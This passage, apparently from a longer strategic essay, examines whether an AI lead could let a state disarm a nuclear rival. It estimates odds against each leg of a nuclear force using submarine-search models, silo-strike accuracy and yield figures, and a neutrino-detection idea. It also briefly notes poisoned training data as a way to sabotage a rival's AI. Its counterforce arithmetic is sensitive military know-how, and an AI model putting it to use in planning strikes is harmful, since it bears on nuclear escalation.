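Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises to get about a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. Carlsmith acknowledges the biases that Yudkowsky describes, but answers that compressing an argument into a few premises can hide how many things have to go right, and that some outcomes require many conditions. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. The increase fits the claim in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that the method gives systematically low answers, but one revised forecast is weak evidence.

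Silver's forecast is also only one case. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, although Business Insider reported that Silver later admitted he had "basically got the Republican race wrong". The implied 25 percent for the last two stages is harder to defend, because Trump's successes by then had shown how strong the campaign was.

A disarming strike depends on many conditions more clearly than a nomination does. A political analyst can divide a primary into stages in many ways, and the same voters decide most of them. The legs of a nuclear force exist whether or not an analyst lists them, and one missile submarine left at sea can retaliate. Asking only whether AI will make a disarming strike possible would obscure that possibility. It is better to keep the legs separate and estimate the chance of success against each, assuming that the attacker has the AI lead and has succeeded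 against the others.

### How general AI progress is

An AI lead can act as a common cause only if a state that leads in one kind of intellectual work also leads in the others. Researchers have tested something close to this by scoring many models on many benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation a single factor could explain. That share was 79.4 percent for a recent set of leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). By comparison, one factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

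Krakauer found an even higher figure, 90 percent, for 19 models on five benchmarks, but gives reasons for caution. Newer models are better at almost everything, so comparing them with older ones produces strong correlations even if the skills are largely unrelated. Many models also learn from overlapping data. When Krakauer divided the models by period, the share was 92 percent for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64 percent for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may not be real.

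*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one score per model predicts most results well, but it cites an analysis that detected a second factor. Models that scored high on this factor were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A military engineer who needed software, physics and image analysis would notice the difference.

Benchmark studies have a further limit that larger samples would not remove. If every model fails a test, the scores do not vary and the test adds nothing to the correlation. The studies can therefore show that the leader in one field tends to lead in others, but not that any model can find a submarine.

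METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Pimpale cites METR's comparison of different domains as evidence that abilities have been growing at roughly the same rate in each. Abilities that grow at the same rate can still reach a given level at different times. If the time horizon for software were 64 times as long as for mechanical design, and both doubled every four months, mechanical design would reach today's software level after six doublings, or two years. Pimpale accepts that present abilities are "spiky", with visual and physical reasoning behind coding and mathematics, but attributes this to a shortage of training data that AI companies could pay to fix.

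Pimpale points out that AI models have already made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Weapons research draws on both fields. But an attacker can't pick the problems that suit its tools, as mathematicians and physicists can, because it needs a solution for every leg that can retaliate.

This evidence makes it likely that a state with a large AI lead would be ahead in designing radar, drones, interceptors and guidance systems at the same time. It is much weaker evidence that the lead would be large enough in each case. Suppose AI multiplies engineering productivity by the same unknown factor in every field, and the attacker needs a factor of 3 to track launchers, 10 to build a missile shield and 100 to find submarines. Suppose the chances of reaching those levels are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. If they were independent, the chance of reaching all three would be 0.02. Because one factor drives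 all three, the joint chance is instead 0.05, since a factor of 100 also meets the two lower requirements. Even perfect correlation can't raise the joint chance above the chance of meeting the hardest requirement.

A uniform fall in costs would have similarly uneven effects. A tenfold cut would reduce MacDonald's estimate for tracking launchers from a few hundred billion dollars to tens of billions. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's, and the same cut would bring that to about $350 billion. Both might then be affordable, but a shield against Russia's far larger arsenal would cost much more.

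### When the defender has AI too

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could improve many parts of an attack, but doubt that it would improve them all enough before the defender responded. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. In most areas the defender can adapt without the best technology, for example by putting netting over roads or making its launchers drive faster. If AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, a dangerous window could open, and Lalwani says this could really change the calculation. Even then, Winter-Levy expects that armed forces would take much longer to absorb a breakthrough than it took to achieve.

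The defender can also add to the attacker's requirements. Winter-Levy points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo under development, which a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would not stop. A state could also hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory before a war. Pimpale's six requirements describe today's forces, and a defender that saw an AI-equipped rival close to meeting all six would have strong reason to add another.

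A common cause also gives the defender a single target, because sabotaging one training run could set back every weapon project that depended on the new model. Pimpale lists supply-chain disruption and poisoned training data among the possible methods, but thinks they would work only before the lead grew large. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, and argue that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts.

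Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks that prediction into three steps. Delaney gives a 0.7 chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 0.6 chance that it would then act, and a 0.6 chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 0.25. Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the multiplication doesn't require the three premises to be independent, though Delaney describes them as largely so. Delaney also notes that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of nuclear warheads working, and that the gap between the two sides is what counts, rather than who reaches some threshold first.

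The AI gap between the United States and China has been small. Earlier in 2026, Pimpale put it at seven months and thought it could easily reverse. Aschenbrenner thinks that a two-year lead would be decisive, and that China could compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats a rival's own AI as the deciding factor in whether its deterrent survives. It concludes that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, even though China has fewer warheads than Russia, because China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces. China's existing weapons would give it time to build better protected ones. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its forces will eventually become obsolete. It argues that the smaller nuclear powers would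 be even easier to overcome.

In the essay, Russia is defeated mostly through economic decline followed by political collapse, as happened to the Soviet Union. This would not be a disarming strike, and poverty alone does not remove a deterrent. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet have little power to coerce it. The essay gives a low chance of disarming a country by destroying its weapons alone.

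Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the best, because depending on another country's AI would be a security risk for its armed forces. Pimpale grants that China could supply Russia with advanced models and the computing power to run them. But Russia's generals might reasonably fear hidden flaws in a Chinese model, and China could withdraw its help.

AI available to both sides helps the defender protect several legs of its force at once, just as it helps the attacker threaten them. The model that helps one navy interpret sonar can help the other design a quieter propeller, and the defender can test its camouflage with software that recognises launchers. These invented figures show the attacker's chances in three situations.

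| Requirement | Neither side has advanced AI | Only the attacker has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every mobile launcher | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Find every submarine | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hit silos and bombers in time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.0015 | 0.28 | 0.015 |

In this example, AI helps the attacker more than the defender on every row, so the joint chance of success rises tenfold even when both sides have AI, but only to 0.015, compared with 0.28 when the attacker alone has it. If an attacker thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival has no comparable AI, its overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.015, or about 0.095. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which the rival has no comparable AI.

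Dependence affects the defender differently because it needs to save only one leg. Suppose the defender starts three projects, one to protect each leg, and each has a 0.4 chance of working. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. If all three depend on whether the defender's AI is good enough, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 0.4. A state that doubts its AI therefore has good reason to put some effort into measures that do not need AI, such as covering roads and keeping more submarines at sea.

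## Faster undersea research, and what each leg still demands

Keeping more submarines at sea protects a state only while its rival cannot find them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, suppose that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030 onwards. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that boat retired.

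This is a thought experiment about the growth of knowledge, and it does not predict dates. Several slower steps separate a laboratory discovery from a weapon that reaches every submarine in time.

### From a signal to a weapon

Pruet and colleagues discuss magnetic sensing as one possible way to find submarines. A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and Stefanick notes that, unlike a wake on the surface, this distortion does not depend on the boat's depth or speed. But it weakens with the cube of distance, so an instrument 1,000 times more sensitive detects a submarine only ten times farther away. Pimpale puts the range of ordinary instruments at a few hundred metres, and reports that a 2017 Chinese detector using superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, could reach six kilometres.

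Superconductors usually have to be very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for ones that work at higher temperatures, which would make it more practical to spread detectors across the ocean. According to Pruet and colleagues, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough as of February 2026.

A detector that works in the laboratory then needs sea trials in different places and seasons. Stefanick knows of no comprehensive study of how well neural networks for sonar cope with such variation, and published networks still do worse when the signal is weak. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* describes modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer surface water bends sound downwards and could sharply reduce sonar range in the North Atlantic and western Pacific. Software trained on old recordings may therefore need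 new ones as the sea warms, and faster training would not shorten the time it takes to record a year of ocean noise.

An attacker would next have to produce enough detectors. A detector with a range of six kilometres covers 113 square kilometres. Stefanick assumes that Russian missile submarines patrol about three million square kilometres, so covering that area would take some 27,000 detectors even if their circles left no gaps and didn't overlap. Chinese patrol areas are about the same size, and American ones are at least ten times larger.

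Many of the detectors would have to go into waters that the submarines' owner guards, where, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, they would risk sabotage and interference. The attacker's own submarines would also be at risk there. Stefanick describes two simultaneous searches, in which an attack submarine looks for a missile submarine while the defender uses sensors to detect the attack submarine as it passes. If both searches proceed at steady rates, the defender's chance of succeeding first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With equal rates, an attack submarine has an even chance of finding its target before being found. Five attack submarines in independent contests would have about a 3 percent chance of all succeeding, or 0.1 percent if the defender installs enough sensors to search three times as fast.

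Stefanick also calculates how long a search would take if nobody interfered with it. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines, each within a known area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two attack submarines search each area, moving at ten kilometres an hour and detecting anything within ten kilometres. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, the attacker needs about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any particular one, and the chance of having found all five by then is 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 percent.

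The standard formula for a random search gives nearly the same results. The chance of finding one boat within *t* days is

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

If better sensors extended the detection range tenfold, to 100 kilometres, the average time to find a given submarine would fall from 63 days to 6.3. Reaching a 90 percent chance of finding all five would still take about 24 days, and the attacker would have to keep following each submarine it had already found.

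The calculation treats the five searches as independent, but they all depend on the same estimate of the detection range. If the true range is five kilometres, every search is slower, and the chance of finding all five boats in 180 days falls to about a quarter. An error in the estimate therefore affects all the searches together, as a shared bias affects all the warheads aimed at silos.

Stefanick notes that tracking software can lose its target when false alarms exceed a certain density, even with unlimited computing resources. The attacker would then need better sensors or more of them.

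Finally, a weapon has to arrive before the submarine has gone far. An attacker that loses contact for an hour with a boat moving at five knots needs at least seven of Pimpale's one-megaton depth charges to cover everywhere the boat could be. After six hours, the attacker needs about 235.

### How much faster thinking can save

Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because people could not run the experiments fast enough. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction *p* of a programme's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

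1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year programme spends half its time on design, analysis and software and half on building, testing and installing equipment. If AI makes the design, analysis and software work ten times as fast, the programme takes 5.5 years. Even if that work took no time, the programme would still take five years.

A tenfold gain for the whole field, as in the thought experiment, is therefore possible only if physical work takes less than a tenth of the time or if AI speeds up the physical work too. Some tasks may meet one of these conditions. Software that picks out a faint sound from existing recordings needs no new hardware, and better simulations may let engineers skip some trials. Hardware takes longer. Pimpale expects surveillance satellites to take at least a year or two, and new submarines five to seven years at best, even with AI doing almost all the design.

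Amdahl's law also means that the same AI can speed up work against some legs much more than others. Suppose thinking takes up 90 percent of the work on missile guidance, 50 percent of the work on tracking launchers and 20 percent of the work on an undersea sensor network. AI that thinks ten times as fast would speed up the three programmes by factors of 5.3, 1.8 and 1.2. These shares are invented, but unequal shares would make success against the legs less correlated even if the AI were equally good at every subject.

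Armed forces also need time to adopt what engineers build. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and only secondarily on the technology.

### What stands in the way for each leg

Faster research helps most where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge that AI can supply, but for most of the legs the obstacle is something else.

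| Target | Main obstacle | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | The missiles may leave before the warheads arrive | Speed |
| Bombers | The crews may take off on warning | Speed |
| Mobile launchers | Watching a whole country continuously, despite tunnels and decoys | Known technology at greater scale |
| Submarines at sea | No known signal reliably reveals a slow, deep boat from far away | Unknown physics, then scale and speed |
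| Buried command posts | Getting a very heavy weapon far inland within minutes | Known technology, then speed |

Destroying silos requires no new physics. Pimpale expects AI to improve missile guidance fairly easily, because much of the work is signal processing and software. A five-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with a CEP of 50 metres, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. However, better accuracy does not shorten a warhead's flight time.

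If the bombers take off in time, the attacker has to shoot down stealthy or supersonic aircraft, which Pimpale considers very difficult.

Pimpale says AI research is not the limiting factor in tracking mobile launchers, since a state could already build a satellite constellation that follows trucks. If the defender moved the launchers into sealed tunnels, the attacker might try ground sensors disguised as rocks. It would need many to cover a route, and a defender who found one would probably search for the rest. Drones could look more closely, but most are slow, and Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot them down.

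A scientific discovery could matter most for the submarine leg. Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off at a rate of perhaps 10¹⁸ a second and that no material can block. At a distance of 100 kilometres, about eight million would cross each square metre every second. Almost all of them would pass through a detector without a trace, as they pass through the earth, which is why the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan contains about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic because a recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms, and because quantum effects might allow far smaller detectors. But nobody knows whether the quantum approach is physically possible.

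AI might answer that question sooner but cannot change the answer, which would also apply to only one leg. A compact neutrino detector would reveal nuclear submarines but not mobile launchers, and a laser that senses exhaust fumes would do the reverse. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that mobile launchers give off a signal an attacker can use from a distance, and an independent 0.2 chance that slow, deep submarines do. Even an AI that could exploit every signal in nature would then have only a 0.19 chance of finding both.

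An attacker usually knows where the buried command posts are. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, but Pimpale is less sure. The United States once worked on a nuclear weapon that would penetrate the ground before exploding. Pimpale estimates that with a 1.2-megaton warhead it could have destroyed targets 480 to 850 metres down, depending on how the tunnels were lined. The bunker under Mount Yamantau in Russia, at 914 metres, would survive that. But if the depth a weapon can reach grows with the cube root of its yield, a warhead eight times as powerful would reach twice as deep, and Pimpale calculates that this 9.6-megaton warhead could destroy Yamantau too. Existing designs are so heavy that only bombers can carry them, and a bomber would have trouble reaching the middle of Russia before the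 rest of the strike alerted the Russians.

### Twenty years, or two to five

In early 2025, Stefanick expected missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in 2026 and also thought it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines would emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and that it did so gradually.

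Pimpale estimates that a state could be able to disarm its rivals within two to five years of gaining a sufficient AI lead. This estimate includes two to four years for a system to find submarines and three to five years for missile defence.

The two forecasts do not necessarily conflict, because Pimpale's assumes a lead that no state may ever gain. If a state gained that lead in 2035 and Pimpale was right, the submarines would become vulnerable between 2037 and 2039, well within Stefanick's 20 years. But if there were a 20 percent chance of a state gaining the lead, and a 30 percent chance of Pimpale's estimate being right if one did, the chance of the submarines becoming vulnerable in this way would be only 6 percent.

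Stefanick and Pimpale disagree mainly about who would benefit from new technology. Stefanick assumes that both sides improve in parallel, and that a state can install new sensors near its own coast sooner than a distant enemy can. Stefanick treats AI mainly as a way to process sonar data and create deceptive signals, and does not consider AI that speeds up research in general. Pimpale grants that Stefanick may well be right about technology both sides have, but expects AI to put one side many years ahead.

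They also consider different attacks. Stefanick asks whether submarines could survive a long crisis or conventional war while their own navy watches for intruders. Pimpale's attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when few boats are at sea, and relies on missile defence to intercept missiles from any boats it misses. This attacker has fewer boats to find, but it must know where they all are at the same moment.

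Pimpale argues that the attacker could field new sensors before the defender could redesign its submarines, but the defender may not need new submarines. It could send more of its existing boats to sea, or use decoys, which Stefanick says can be as simple as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. The defender can start with whichever adequate countermeasure is quickest, while the attacker has to wait for the slowest part of its system.

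Like Pimpale, David Stupples, a specialist in electronic systems, expects rapid change. Asia Times reports his forecast that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. The article also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London on Chinese claims that such an AI system would cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent. They caution that this would require layers of interconnected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on each target. Even if the claim were true, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one of nine American boats at sea survived, assuming their chances of survival were independent.

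Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger evidence on known detection methods, but their forecasts are much less informative about what would happen if one state's research suddenly moved decades ahead. Pimpale considers that case, but the estimate of two to five years is a judgement about projects nobody has attempted. Pimpale names production as the largest technical uncertainty.

### Programmes that get in each other's way

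To meet that schedule, the attacker would have to build satellites, drones, warheads and interceptors at the same time. The same AI might design them all, but the programmes would compete for rockets, factories and crews.

Pimpale's missile defence needs about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, each weighing roughly a tonne. A rocket carrying 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times to launch them, which would take nearly three years at one flight a day. Small radar satellites would add few launches, since 2,100 of the 85-kilogram ICEYE type weigh less than 200 tonnes. Competition for parts could be a bigger problem, because the interceptors and the lidar satellites would both need good optics and electronics. Pimpale expects launch rates and production lines, rather than design, to determine when a missile defence is ready.

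Attack submarines are also scarce. In Stefanick's example, the United States assigns ten of its roughly 50 to the Russian patrol areas and ten to the Chinese ones. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would want the same submarines to stop Chinese ships and protect American aircraft carriers. Warheads are limited too. If the attacker has to use seven depth charges because it lost track of a submarine for an hour, it has seven fewer warheads for other targets.

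Shared factories can also create positive dependence. Pimpale worries that mass production relies on knowledge that experienced workers have never written down, which would make that knowledge hard for AI to learn. If so, the satellites, drones and interceptors might all be delayed for the same reason.

Progress against one leg can also make another leg harder to attack, because the defender reacts to the progress it sees. Pimpale expects that a state which thought its submarines were vulnerable might start sending its mobile launchers out on patrol routinely. With the invented figures used earlier, those patrols would reduce the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher from 0.8 to 0.1. If the attacker had a 0.5 chance of finding every submarine, its chance of destroying both forces would fall from 0.4 to 0.05.

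States have reacted strongly to much smaller steps. When the United States placed a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea, China protested vehemently, even though the battery had an obvious use against North Korea. One objection was that the system might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. Pimpale thinks a constellation of lidar satellites would be more alarming because it would be useful mainly for finding submarines. Pimpale also thinks nobody could disguise a large constellation of interceptors.

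The attacker could hide its early research more easily. Pruet and colleagues point out that a discovery made inside a data centre might be almost impossible for an outsider to see. But early research is also the stage that AI shortens most. Sea trials, production and deployment take longer and are easier to observe, so the defender would probably have some warning while the attacker still had the slowest work to do.

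The defender can use much of the same technology. Fetter and Sankaran note that emerging technologies may give it new ways to deceive an attacker and more robust communications and warning. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception and to field more weapons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare counters to a rival's fast-changing AI weapons, whoever is ahead in the AI race.

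### If industry is automated too

Someone who expects a very fast transformation, like Aschenbrenner with his robot factories, could reply that these limits assume human workers. If robots did the building and testing, the physical half of the ten-year programme would also shrink. If that half went five times as fast and the thinking took no time, the programme would take one year instead of ten, matching the tenfold gain in the thought experiment. More factories and rockets would also reduce competition between the programmes.

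This is the best answer to the argument from Amdahl's law, and it would be a mistake to treat the physical share of the work as fixed. But Pimpale's 2026 assessment gives much stronger reasons to expect automated programming, which is already widely used, than automated hardware work. It calls the automation of hardware design "more speculative", though it predicts that AI companies will buy the necessary training data once automating that work becomes valuable enough.

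Robots that handled parts reliably would speed up assembly, and they might learn some of the unwritten knowledge by doing the work. But a state would have to build the robots first, and it would still have to wait for a winter storm to test a sensor in one. A defender with automated factories could also produce decoys in large numbers, and a decoy is simpler to make than the sensor needed to recognise it.

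### A strike that nobody can rehearse

Even if an attacker had finished all of this equipment, it could test only the parts, not the whole strike against the real targets. It could fly its missiles, follow its own trucks by satellite and hunt its own submarines. It could also partly check its tracking of enemy submarines by predicting when each one would return to port.

A strike can remain doubtful even after every component has passed its tests. If a component passes all 100 of its tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the strike depends on 20 such components, and each fails independently 3 percent of the time, the chance that all of them work is only 54 percent. Testing components separately would also miss faults that appear only when they have to work together.

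Pimpale regards coordination as by far the biggest uncertainty in pre-empting a rival's decision to launch on warning. Several branches of the armed forces would need months to prepare the attack, and a leak could cause the defender to disperse its weapons. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon makes a broader argument. He thinks a disarming strike is unachievable against a well-prepared nuclear power, even with artificial general intelligence, because the strike is complex and impossible to test and the defender has many options. That may be too strong if the attacker's lead in AI is decades long, but testing would remain difficult however large the lead was.

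Simulation would help an attacker, and better AI could run far more detailed simulations. But a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours when discussing cyberattacks. An attacker that did not know about a hidden launcher would leave it out of every simulation, so running more of them would not reveal the mistake.

An attacker might therefore have to rely on the judgement of an AI system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. There is more reason for doubt if the same system interprets the data on every leg, because a single flaw could make it wrongly report that it had found the submarines, the launchers and the bombers. A president might still take the three reports as separate reasons for confidence.

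Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the attacker has located everything. A checking system gives a positive result 95 percent of the time when this is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. One positive result raises the chance to 0.51. Positive results from three systems with independent errors raise it to 0.99. If all three share the same errors, the second and third results add nothing, and the chance stays at 0.51.

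Shared errors could come from misleading data that an enemy supplies deliberately. Winter-Levy suggests that an enemy might alter its missile tests if it expected others to watch them. Shared errors could also come from a wrong theory that an AI uses to make good predictions. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could keep researchers attached to flawed theories for longer by improving their predictions. A theory of how submarines disturb the sea might work throughout peacetime trials and fail when crews operated their boats differently in a crisis.

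Using several AI systems would reduce this risk only if they tended to fail in different cases. When Ron and colleagues had many AI systems write the same program, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Systems that learned from the same intelligence reports might also miss the same submarine. A better check would use different evidence, for example by sending an attack submarine to confirm a boat's position. But if the defender detected the attack submarine, the attacker could lose the advantage of surprise.
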